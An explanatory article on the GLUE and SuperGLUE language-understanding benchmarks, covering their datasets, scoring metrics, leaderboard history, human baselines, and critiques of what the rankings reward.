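# Leaderboard benchmarks for language understanding: GLUE, SuperGLUE and the case for targeted tests

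## Test corpora, test suites and leaderboards

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a public competition for computer systems that process English sentences. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind set it up in 2018, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. Both are benchmarks, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines as a dataset or group of datasets, together with a metric, that a research community has adopted as its shared means of comparing methods. More precisely, GLUE is a benchmark suite made up of nine existing datasets. A system's average score across them determines its place on a leaderboard, a public ranking of the systems that researchers submit.

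On the narrowest reading, a system that comes first in that ranking has shown only that its average over nine datasets was the highest so far. The benchmark's name and its builders' aim suggest a good deal more. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) observed in *GLUE* that people understand language in a general, flexible and robust way, whereas most systems of the time did one task and struggled with unfamiliar kinds of text. They hoped to encourage models that get beyond "superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". How far a high average supports this broader reading is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

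### Held-out data and how to score it

Suppose someone collects 1,000 film reviews, labels each one positive or negative, shuffles them, and sets 200 aside. The other 800 are the training data, which a system uses to adjust itself until its labels match the human ones. The 200 are the test data, which the system must label without access to the answers. Memorising the 800 does not help with the 200, so a good score has to come from some pattern that holds in both. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

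This trick is limited because a score on the 200 test reviews estimates only how the system would do on further reviews from the same website. If the site asks unhappy customers for their reasons, negative reviews will be longer, and a system could score well by learning to label long reviews negative. It would do well on the test reviews, which share this pattern, but fail on newspaper reviews. Researchers call such an accidental pattern an annotation artifact when it lets a system predict the label without the intended skill. Hardt describes several complaints from critics, including that researchers end up, over time, with models that exploit artifacts, so test scores misrepresent what the models can do.

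The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items that a system labels correctly. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 70 of 100 test sentences are grammatical, a program that always answers "grammatical" has an accuracy of 70% without analysing any of them. Real datasets can be unbalanced too. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the sentence pairs in one of GLUE's paraphrase datasets are paraphrases, while 63% of the question pairs in another are not.

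F1 is a partial remedy. It combines precision (the share of sentences the system called grammatical that really are) with recall (the share of grammatical sentences that the system found). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so F1 is low if either of them is low. The program that always answers "grammatical" has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives it an F1 of 0.82 and still overstates its ability. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If the aim were to find the ungrammatical sentences, the same program would find none of them and score 0.

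The Matthews correlation treats the two answers alike. Write TP and TN for the positive and negative items that the system gets right, FP for the negatives it wrongly calls positive, and FN for the positives it misses. The correlation is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. For the program with only one answer the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Compare a second program that gets 60 of the 70 grammatical sentences right and 20 of the 30 ungrammatical ones:

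| Program | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "grammatical" | 70% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Right on 60 of 70 and 20 of 30 | 80% | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The two have similar F1 scores, although one of them does nothing. GLUE uses the Matthews correlation for its grammaticality dataset, and both accuracy and F1 for the two paraphrase datasets, which have imbalanced classes.

### Inference, pretraining and fine-tuning

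Natural language inference (NLI) is the task that comes up most often in arguments about GLUE. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A small girl wearing a pink jacket is riding on a carousel." The hypothesis "The carousel is moving" follows from it. "The girl is asleep in bed" would contradict it, and "The girl's mother is watching" would be neutral, since it may or may not be true. Wang and colleagues value the format because the answer for a single pair can depend on almost anything, from the grammar of a clause to knowledge of the world. This breadth also makes an accuracy figure hard to interpret on its own, because a correct answer does not show which skill produced it, or whether any did.

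Most of the systems that rose up the GLUE ranking learned in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a large amount of ordinary text without human labels, for instance by guessing hidden words. To fill the gap in "She put the kettle on to make some ___", it has to learn something about both English and kettles. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on the labelled examples of one task, such as the 2,500 or so training pairs in RTE, GLUE's smallest standard inference dataset. That is far too few to learn English from, but may be enough for a model that already knows a good deal of English to adapt to the task. Wang and colleagues included small training sets partly because they expected them to favour models that carry over knowledge from elsewhere. But fine-tuning also gives the model examples from the same source as the test items, including their artifacts.

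### The common task framework

Ranking systems on shared test data predates GLUE by three decades. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM researcher who did much to establish the practice, Liberman (2010) begins its history with John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he wrote a scathing letter about speech recognition, complaining that researchers behaved like "mad inventors": each built an elaborate system, it failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained sure knowledge that others could build on. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Most American groups then left the field or retreated to very small problems.

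Jelinek's group at IBM, which took up speech recognition in 1972, avoided the charge by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets, with a metric that a computer could calculate and that everyone knew in advance. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne brought the method into a new speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and made research groups compete with each other. Researchers later named the arrangement the common task framework. It needs labelled training data that all can use, enrolled competitors who build systems from those data, and a referee who runs the finished systems on test data the competitors have not seen and reports the scores. Pallett (1989), who refereed DARPA's speech tests, describes a uniform scoring procedure with its own software and four rounds of tests between March 1987 and February 1989. In the early rounds, the company BBN competed against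 Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the research institute SRI.

Common tests first of all solved a problem of trust. A laboratory that chose its own test material and way of counting errors could always report success, and its funder could not check. With a common test, laboratories reported improvements as scores that rivals could try to beat. Some researchers complained that the constant testing was like being back in kindergarten. But Liberman credits the method with making it easier for newcomers to enter the field, giving scattered researchers shared goals, and proving gradual progress, which kept money coming for decades before there was a product to show. Many small gains, rather than a single breakthrough, made speech recognition and machine translation work well enough for many uses.

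These tasks were narrow and practical, which left little doubt about what the tests measured. The number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, for example, is very close to what its buyer wants to know. Understanding can't be counted this way, so someone has to choose tasks to represent it. Raji and colleagues object that general benchmarks such as GLUE extend the framework beyond the purpose for which DARPA's researchers adopted it.

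### Sampled items and constructed items

Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, distinguish test corpora, which are pieces of naturally occurring text, from test suites, which are lists of sentences constructed for testing. A test corpus of film reviews might include "Went with my sister on Friday, popcorn was stale, but the last half hour won us both over", labelled positive. A system could label it correctly by interpreting "but" correctly, by spotting "won", or by luck. A test suite might include the pair "The ending is clever", labelled positive, and "The ending is not clever", labelled negative. This is a minimal pair, two items that differ in only one respect, so a system that gives both the same label has mishandled "not".

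The two kinds of test also weight items differently, because in a corpus the frequent kinds dominate the score. If the correct label depends on a "not" in 30 of 1,000 reviews, a system that ignores the word loses at most three percentage points, and it can finish above a rival that handles negation perfectly but does slightly worse on the other 970. On a suite of fifty pairs like the one about the ending, the first system would get exactly half the items right, since it gives both members of each pair the same label. *TSNLP*, a report by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues on a European project that built such suites in the 1990s, lists control over the data as one of the chief advantages of test suites, along with systematic and exhaustive coverage and the deliberate inclusion of ill-formed sentences.

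Balkan and colleagues regarded corpora and test suites as complementary. Constructions in a corpus are known to occur in real use, whereas the writer of a suite may spend effort on sentences that no one utters. They also thought suites worked best for syntax, where linguists already had a fairly complete list of what to test. Meaning was harder to test because so much of it depends on context that an isolated sentence leaves out. The early case for test suites was therefore mainly about grammar, and it applies only partly to a benchmark of understanding.

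### SentEval and decaNLP

The two benchmarks most similar to GLUE, both from 2018, also drew on existing datasets. SentEval, from Facebook's AI laboratory, scored sentence encoders, programs that turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. SentEval left the encoder unchanged. For most tasks, it trained a small classifier to predict the label from the encoder's numbers, and used the classifier's accuracy to measure how much useful information they held. The tasks included NLI, detecting paraphrases, sorting questions by type and judging the sentiment of film and product reviews. For some similarity datasets, SentEval used no classifier and instead checked whether sentences that people rated as close in meaning also had similar numbers.

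Conneau and Kiela chose the tasks by what appeared to be the consensus of the field. Their purpose was largely practical, since laboratories had been using different preparation and settings on small datasets, which made published figures hard to compare. They reported each task separately and gave no overall average. On one set of film reviews, they tested a baseline that averages the numbers representing each word. This method ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It scored 77.4, while InferSent, a trained sentence encoder, scored 81.1. A system can evidently do most of what this dataset tests without using word order.

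Wang and colleagues thought that SentEval relied too heavily on sentiment tasks and that some of its tasks were already nearly solved. They also objected that an encoder that processes each sentence separately cannot align the words of a premise with those of a hypothesis, as the best inference systems of the time did. GLUE therefore accepts any system that can produce answers for its nine tasks.

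decaNLP, from the software company Salesforce, went further in the direction of a single general system. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, took ten public datasets and recast every one as question answering. For translation, the system receives an English sentence along with the question of what it is in German; for NLI, it receives the premise as context and a question that contains the hypothesis. The ten tasks range from summarising news articles to writing database queries. Each has a metric between 0 and 100, and the sum is the decaScore, with a maximum of 1,000. The best of their own models that learned all ten tasks together reached 571.7 on the validation data, a portion set aside for checking models during development.

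McCann and colleagues preferred a plain sum to avoid deciding how much each metric should weigh, but a sum gives every metric equal weight, whatever the size of its test set. decaNLP has 100 test items for pronouns and 20,000 for NLI, so one more correct pronoun adds as much to the decaScore as 200 more correct inferences.

GLUE also summarizes performance on a mixed set of tasks in one score, though Wang and colleagues considered it less ambitious and more immediately practical than turning all of language processing into question answering. A competitor only had to do well on a limited set of tasks, and could use methods similar to those already in use for them.

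## GLUE: nine existing datasets and one average

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets because language processing researchers had implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. Reuse also suited GLUE's intended audience, which included researchers from outside the field. Bowman, one of the builders, recalls in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* that these researchers were increasingly trying out new techniques on language tasks but did not always choose significant open problems. GLUE gave them problems that specialists considered open, along with metrics, baselines and code.

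Researchers had accepted each dataset for its original purpose, but they had not agreed that these nine together could represent language understanding.

To keep participation simple, the builders allowed only sentences or pairs of sentences as input and only a label or a number as output, so no task requires a system to write anything. Bowman does not regard this as a limitation, because he considers writing hard and important but mostly separate from understanding.

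| Dataset | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | Online news | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
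| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | The website Quora | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Headlines, captions, inference data | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | Ten kinds of text, including fiction and speech | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia, through SQuAD | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
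| RTE | Entailment or not? | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Entailment or not? | Pronoun puzzles, fiction | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

For STS-B, the Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between a system's similarity ratings and the human ratings is to a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only how the two sets of ratings rank the sentence pairs. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of text as its training data and one from different kinds.

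The datasets overlap a good deal in what they test. Four of the nine are inference tasks, so inference makes up 44% of the final score, and three more compare the meanings of two sentences. An anonymous reviewer of SuperGLUE for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) welcomed its smaller number of datasets. The reviewer thought that having fewer similar datasets would make the benchmark less focused on inference and might let researchers analyse each one in more depth.

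### Conversions to sentence pairs

Wang and colleagues had to convert some of the datasets to fit the format. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains Wikipedia paragraphs and questions that annotators wrote about them. In the original task, a system marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph and discarded pairs with few words in common. For each pair, the system decides whether the sentence contains the answer. If the question is "When did the bridge open?", the sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932" contains the answer, but "Traffic on the bridge doubled in the decade after it opened" does not, though it shares just as many words with the question.

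The builders deliberately looked for such distractors when they made the new dataset, QNLI. In half the cases they selected, the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer. In the other half it did, but another sentence was almost as similar. QNLI is easier than SQuAD in that a system need not find the exact words of the answer, and harder in that the answer may be missing, so scores on the two have no systematic relation. This slightly weakens the case for reuse, because researchers had agreed only that SQuAD was challenging, and QNLI was new.

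The first release of QNLI also had a flaw, which Wang and colleagues describe only as an artifact that made it possible to treat the task as an easier one. Results from Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, suggest that the easier task was ranking. Their Microsoft system, MT-DNN, compared the candidate sentences for a question and picked the best, instead of judging each question-sentence pair alone. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to the sentence with the answer and 0.6 to a sentence without it. If it accepts every sentence that scores above 0.5, it gets one of the two wrong. If it accepts only the higher-scoring sentence, using the fact that exactly one is right, it classifies both correctly.

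On the development data of the first release, BERT, a pretrained model from Google, had an accuracy of 90.5% when it judged each pair separately. A version that started from the same pretrained BERT but ranked the candidates instead reached 96.1%, and the full MT-DNN, which also learned from GLUE's other tasks, reached 97.4%. The first release expired on 30 January 2019. On its replacement, MT-DNN scored 92.9% and BERT 92.4%, so MT-DNN's lead over BERT shrank from 6.9 points to 0.5. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) lists the first version as a ranking task and the current one as ordinary classification.

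The replacement did not end the practice. *RoBERTa* (2019), which describes a more thoroughly trained BERT, reports that recent leaderboard entries still ranked candidates for QNLI, now using candidates from the training set as well. RoBERTa's developers did the same for their own entry, while acknowledging that it "significantly simplifies the task". Their entry scored 98.9% on the test data, while a single RoBERTa model that judged pairs one by one scored 94.7% on the development data. The entry combined several models, which must explain some of the gap, but the two figures are also for different tasks, both reported as QNLI.

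The pattern recurs in later benchmarks modelled on GLUE. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports that, for a Turkish benchmark, a language model wrote new questions about some 24,000 paragraphs. The builders paired each sentence that contains an answer with another from the same paragraph that does not. This prevents a system from relying on the topic, but may also let it compare the two candidates, much as in the first version of QNLI.

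For RTE, Wang and colleagues merged data from the first, second, third and fifth of the annual Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions. They left out the fourth because its data was not publicly available, and the sixth and seventh because they did not fit the usual format. Some of the competitions had three labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" were merged into "not entailment". In one item, the premise reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did, but the premise doesn't mention it, so the correct label is "not entailment". A system that knew about the accident could easily get this wrong.

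RTE has a single accuracy figure for data from four competitions, whose labels were not equally reliable. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports, from the original papers, that annotators agreed on 80% of the items in the first competition, between 87% and 90% in the second and third, and 97% in the fifth. GLUE's builders also converted WNLI from puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

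### How the score works

To compute a GLUE score, one first averages the metrics of any task that has two, and then takes the macro-average, the plain mean of the nine task scores. The best baseline in the GLUE paper is a convenient example. It was a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. The builders added attention, which lets the network compare each word of one sentence with each word of the other, and ELMo, a pretrained component that represents a word according to its context. They trained this model on all nine tasks together, with these results on the test data:

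| Dataset | Results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 78.0 and 84.4 | 81.2 |
| QQP | 84.3 and 63.1 | 73.7 |
| STS-B | 74.2 and 72.3 | 73.25 |
| MNLI | 74.1 and 74.5 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Sum | | 630.25 |

Dividing 630.25 by nine gives 70.0, the figure that Nangia and Bowman also give as the state of the benchmark at its launch.

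The CoLA result is a Matthews correlation of 0.336, which the builders multiplied by 100 and listed alongside percentages of correct answers, although the two scales differ. The second program in the earlier example about grammatical sentences had an accuracy of 80% and a Matthews correlation of 0.52. Such a program would add 80 to the sum if CoLA used accuracy, but it adds 52 under GLUE's rule, which lowers its GLUE score by about three points.

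A program that ignores its input and gives one fixed answer throughout each task would still average roughly 40 on GLUE. It would get 0 on CoLA and STS-B, about 33 on MNLI, and about 50 on SST-2, QNLI and RTE. On WNLI, the more common answer would score 65.1, exactly what the baseline scored. Going by the class shares that Wang and colleagues report, always answering "same meaning" would score about 75 on MRPC and 45 on QQP. The baseline's average of 70 is therefore about 30 points above this program's.

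GLUE weights its tasks equally, as decaNLP does, so a single test item counts for more in a small task than in a large one. One of WNLI's 146 items is worth 0.68 points of the WNLI score and, after division by nine, 0.076 points of the GLUE score, while one of QNLI's 5,400 items adds only 0.002. One wrong answer on WNLI therefore takes about 37 more correct answers on QNLI, or about 137 on MNLI, to offset.

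This can matter at the top of the ranking. *RoBERTa* reports that its model led on 25 July 2019 with a GLUE score of 88.5, ahead of XLNet at 88.4. The model's accuracy on WNLI was 89.0%, or 130 of the 146 items. Two more errors there would have lowered its GLUE score by 0.15 points, more than its reported lead. Scores on small test sets also vary more by chance. For a system that is right 65% of the time, the choice of 146 items alone produces a standard error of about four points on WNLI, or 0.4 points on the GLUE score.

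GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, though its builders did not claim that these weights were correct. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept equal weights for the successor benchmark, "lacking a fair criterion" for any others. Counting every test item equally would have been worse, because QQP has about 92% of GLUE's test items and the score would mostly have measured performance on questions from Quora.

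The GLUE leaderboard averages all nine tasks, but some published averages omit one or more. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) describes leaving out WNLI as standard. Omitting it would raise the baseline's average from 70.0 to 70.6.

### Submissions and private labels

To enter the ranking, competitors download the test sentences without their labels, run their system on their own computers and upload its answers. The GLUE website scores the answers and shows the result for each task and the macro-average. It also shows results on a separate diagnostic set, which does not count towards the ranking. Competitors have more freedom than under DARPA's arrangement, in which a referee ran the finished systems, because they can read the test sentences and submit only answers.

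For four datasets (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI), Wang and colleagues obtained labels or whole test items that had never been public. Labels for the other five were already available in some form, so fair scores depend partly on competitors' honesty. The website also limits each user to two submissions a day. Without a limit, someone could submit a hundred slightly different versions of a system and keep the best score, which might be due to chance.

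Some of this selection happens before submission. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, trained the same models at least 20 times from different random starting points. The standard deviation between runs was more than one point on CoLA, RTE and MRPC. Like BERT's developers, they chose the run that did best on the development data for their leaderboard submission, and they advised readers to treat the resulting test scores with caution.

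### Small datasets and shared knowledge

GLUE's rules permit a separate model for each of its nine tasks. But Wang and colleagues wanted good performance to require knowledge shared across tasks, for instance by training one network to do them all. They expected separate models to become uncompetitive eventually because some of the datasets are small.

In the first version of the GLUE paper, from April 2018, Wang and colleagues found that training one model on several tasks brought no substantial improvement over training a separate model for each. In a revision, the best jointly trained model averaged 69.0, compared with 66.2 for the best set of separate models.

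Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each GLUE task separately and then on all of them together, leaving out WNLI. Joint training raised the average on the development data from 84.0 to 85.5. Nearly all of this gain came from RTE, where accuracy rose 11.7 points, from 70.4% to 82.1%. This added about 1.5 points to the eight-task average. No other task changed by more than 0.3 points.

They then tested which tasks had helped, using a refined method in which the predictions of separately trained models help train the joint one. A model trained on RTE alone scored 70.0%. Adding QQP, CoLA and SST-2, which are fairly unrelated to RTE, raised the score to 75.1%, but adding only MNLI raised it to 83.4%, slightly higher than using all the tasks together. MNLI is the same kind of task as RTE, with more than 150 times as many examples. So some of the gain came from training on varied material, but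 most seems to have come from more training on inference.

CoLA supports this reading. It is also fairly small, but no other task in GLUE resembles it. When Liu and colleagues trained one model on all the tasks without further fine-tuning, it scored 58.9 on CoLA, below the 60.5 of BERT fine-tuned on CoLA alone. A small dataset evidently benefits from joint training when the collection includes a large, similar dataset, and the model may do worse on it otherwise.

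The large datasets also reduced the need for models to learn from few examples. Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples per task. Its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, 70.7 and 68.5, so with 500 examples it did worse than the launch baseline trained on all the data. BERT's CoLA score dropped from 60.5 to 37.2, but its QNLI score dropped only from 92.7 to 85.7, perhaps because QNLI and much of BERT's pretraining text both come from Wikipedia.

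Several leading entries combined the two approaches by training a model on all the tasks and then fine-tuning a copy for each. Clark and colleagues objected that this partly defeats the purpose, because it produces a specialist for each task instead of one model that can do them all. Separate models also turned out to be competitive. The RoBERTa entry that led in July 2019 did not use joint training. Its developers fine-tuned five to seven models for each task and combined their answers. Knowledge still passed between tasks, because every model began from the same pretraining, and those for RTE, STS-B and MRPC began from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI.

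## What the GLUE ranking rewarded

Within about fifteen months, the best system on GLUE had passed the human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same test. In the paper that introduced SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues trace the rise in scores from a baseline model pretrained only at the level of single words to XLNet, a pretrained model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. Nangia and Bowman give the human score and a score for May 2019.

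| System | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best baseline without pretraining above single words | 63.7 |
| Model built on ELMo | 66.5 |
| GPT, from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| BERT | 80.2 |
| A version of MT-DNN, May 2019 | 83.9 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 |
| XLNet, early July 2019 | 88.4 |

The first two systems used a separate model for each task. Joint training brought the ELMo system's score to 70.0, the starting score on GLUE. XLNet scored 8.2 points higher than BERT, and 2.8 of those points came from WNLI.

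### The people behind the 87.1

Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts through a crowdsourcing platform. For each task, a worker read brief instructions and practised on 20 items from the development data, where they could click to see the correct answers. Workers who scored below 65% could not continue. Nangia and Bowman set this threshold low because the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. For STS-B, where the answer is a number, Nangia and Bowman used the mean of the five answers.

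"Human vs. Muppet" calls its human score of 87.1 on GLUE conservative, and on CoLA it clearly is. The workers scored 66.4 on that task, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. But the human score is based on the majority answer of five workers, which cancels out individual slips, so a typical worker alone would probably have scored lower.

The workers beat BERT by 23.5 points on RTE and 30.8 on WNLI, but lost to it on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The loss on QQP was large, with an F1 of 59.5 against BERT's 72.1. BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled question pairs, and the workers from 20. Nangia and Bowman could not find a short instruction that matched Quora's labels, so someone could understand two questions and still not know whether Quora would count them as the same.

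To see how much such ambiguity mattered, they looked only at items on which all five workers agreed. The human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This selection somewhat favours the workers, since it drops the items on which they were unsure. Still, it turned the human deficit on MRPC into a small lead, which suggests that unclear labels had lowered the human score there considerably.

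XLNet's overall lead over the human baseline also came from MRPC and QQP, two paraphrase datasets whose labels it predicted much better than the workers did. On the other seven tasks, XLNet averaged 88.8 and the workers 90.0, according to the task scores listed in *RoBERTa*. Without QNLI, where XLNet's entry ranked candidate sentences while the workers judged them one at a time, the averages are about 87 and 90.

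Bowman (2020), in *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, raises the same doubt about such datasets in general. He gives the example of whether "I ate a burrito" entails "I ate a sandwich". People disagree about such items, and he thinks a trained model is probably better than a person at predicting the most common human answer. That is a skill, but a person can lack it and still understand the sentence just as well.

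### What raised the scores

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to ever larger models, more computing power and more data, along with changes in architecture. Transformers, which relate all the words of a text to each other directly, replaced networks that read word by word. Models also began to represent each word using the context on both sides, rather than in isolation. Nobody could tell from the GLUE ranking how much each of these causes contributed, because entries differed in several of them at once. Bowman says that the builders left experimental design to the users.

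*RoBERTa* comes closest to separating the causes. It kept BERT's architecture and main pretraining task, guessing hidden words, and changed the amount of text and the training procedure in stages. The table gives accuracy on MNLI's development data for the large version of each model. The number of text sequences is the batch size times the number of training steps, so it includes repeats.

| Model | Pretraining text | Sequences processed | MNLI accuracy |
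|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6% |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, more text and longest training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2% |
| XLNet, more text | 126 GB | 1 billion | 89.8% |

The models in the first three rows were trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles, and the difference in text size probably comes from data cleaning. Longer training and better settings, without any new text, produced 2.4 points of RoBERTa's 3.6-point gain over BERT. Ten times as much text added 0.3, and training five times as long on it added another 0.9. XLNet's different design did help when it was trained only on BERT's text, but BERT's design reached a higher score with more training. Even RoBERTa's first run took about a day on 1,024 graphics processors.

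XLNet led the GLUE ranking in early July 2019, but the scores did not show why, and a reader could easily have credited its design. A separate replication later showed how much BERT could have gained from what the *RoBERTa* paper calls "more mundane details like dataset size and training time". Pierce's old complaint about speech recognition, that the work gave people experience without being an experiment, applies here in a weaker form, since everyone could at least compare the scores.

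The four leading entries that *RoBERTa* lists for 25 July 2019 scored between 86.3 and 88.5, and all were ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. RoBERTa used five to seven models per task, or 45 to 63 in all. Its developers also searched for good settings separately for each task, and reported that QNLI and WNLI needed task-specific methods to be competitive.

It is hard to say exactly how much ensembling added, because RoBERTa's single-model scores are for development data and its ensemble scores are for test data. The single models scored 96.4% on SST-2 and 86.6% on RTE, and the ensembles scored 96.7% and 88.2%. On CoLA the ensemble did slightly worse, with 67.8 against 68.0. Gains of this size explain little of the rise from BERT's 80.2, but they could easily decide first place, since RoBERTa and XLNet were 0.1 points apart.

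### Rank, cost and robustness

An ensemble of seven models needs roughly seven times as much computing per answer as a single model, and the GLUE score does not account for this. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) develop this point into a general criticism using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat the leaderboard and the practitioner as two consumers of language models and ask how far the two would value the same things.

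A leaderboard's utility depends only on rank. Suppose that on some task a simple model based on short word sequences has an accuracy of 78%, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) 81%, and a BERT-based model 92%. If someone improves the LSTM to 85%, or even 91%, it is still second. But the improvement to 85% may be very useful to a practitioner who needs a small, fast model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that leaderboards give researchers no reason to build light models of about 85% accuracy. They cite the ranking for SNLI, an inference dataset, where most entries were very large models above that level.

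Their second criticism is that leaderboards don't account for the resources a model needs. Practitioners have to consider its size, energy use, training time and response time, and these demands can make a model impractical. Their example is GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). It led on several tasks, but researchers could not fully reproduce it and could use it only through a restricted service.

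The third concerns robustness. A model is more useful if it copes with unfamiliar kinds of text, withstands deliberately misleading inputs or works equally well for all groups of people, but these qualities affect its rank only if the test data measure them.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that efficient models appeared anyway. By their account, ELECTRA can train up to several hundred times faster than traditional BERT-based models with comparable GLUE results, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT while retaining 97% of its language understanding. They reply that developers built these models because efficiency is useful in practice, and that more would exist if leaderboards rewarded it too. This is plausible but hard to test. The GLUE ranking did not account for efficiency, but GLUE scores were still useful for evaluating ELECTRA because they showed that its faster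 training had reduced accuracy only slightly. The criticism therefore applies more to the ranking than to the datasets.

No single ranking could satisfy all practitioners, because they want different things. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures on size, energy use and speed, and to let users re-rank the models using their own weights. For a group with shared needs, such as programmers of multiplayer games, one could estimate the weights by asking questions such as how much they would pay to cut the waiting time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

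### Pretraining without limit

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, objects to how GLUE combines two features. Developers may pretrain a model on any amount of text, and the fine-tuning and test data come from the same source. Linzen calls this Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed evaluation. He grants that it suits engineers who want to plug a finished model into a product, but asks whether it brings research closer to systems that learn language as efficiently as people and generalise like them.

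Linzen estimates that BERT learned from 3.3 billion words, XLNet from 13 billion, RoBERTa from 28 billion and T5, a later Google model, from 130 billion. A person hears or reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, so T5 had at least 1,300 times as much text as a person and BERT at least 33 times as much. A model that learned well from a few tens of millions of words would be a considerable achievement, but it would probably rank below all of these. He doubts that what children see and touch could make up for such a difference, and proposes testing this by training models on other kinds of input as well as text.

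The small datasets that Wang and colleagues included limited the labelled data but not the pretraining text. In *RoBERTa*'s results, ten times as much pretraining text added only 0.3 points on MNLI. This slightly complicates Linzen's argument, but his main point still holds because even the smaller amount was far more than any person hears.

He also argues that a model can do well on the test data by learning a shortcut. In many inference datasets, crowdworkers see a sentence and write another that contradicts it. An easy way to do this is to insert "not", so that "The man is sleeping" becomes "The man is not sleeping". This makes "not" an annotation artifact, and a model learns to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears. The shortcut works on the test data, which come from the same crowdworkers, but fails on the premise "The man is awake" with the hypothesis "The man is not sleeping",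 which is an entailment.

Linzen would keep leaderboards but change what they reward:

- Models would compete with the same pretraining text, in several sizes, some below 100 million words.
- Experts would write controlled test items that say how a competent speaker should answer, and that shortcuts are unlikely to solve.
- Developers would not fine-tune on the benchmark. A model would learn the task from other data, preferably from a few examples.
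- Researchers would test the same architecture in several languages, training it separately on each.
- Results would include a breakdown by linguistic phenomenon, and a headline figure could reward a large gain on one phenomenon even if it came with small losses elsewhere.

He notes that GLUE already had expert-written diagnostic items and scores for each task, and that both got far less attention than the average score. Publishing more detailed results is evidently not enough if models are still ranked by the average.

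### What a shared ranking made possible

Linzen also sees a benefit in having one number to improve, because it lets groups divide the work. Some build tests, others propose methods, and others have the engineering skill and computers to train large models. But he objects that one community was raising GLUE scores while another documented the same models' failures, and that these findings had little effect on how the first community built its models.

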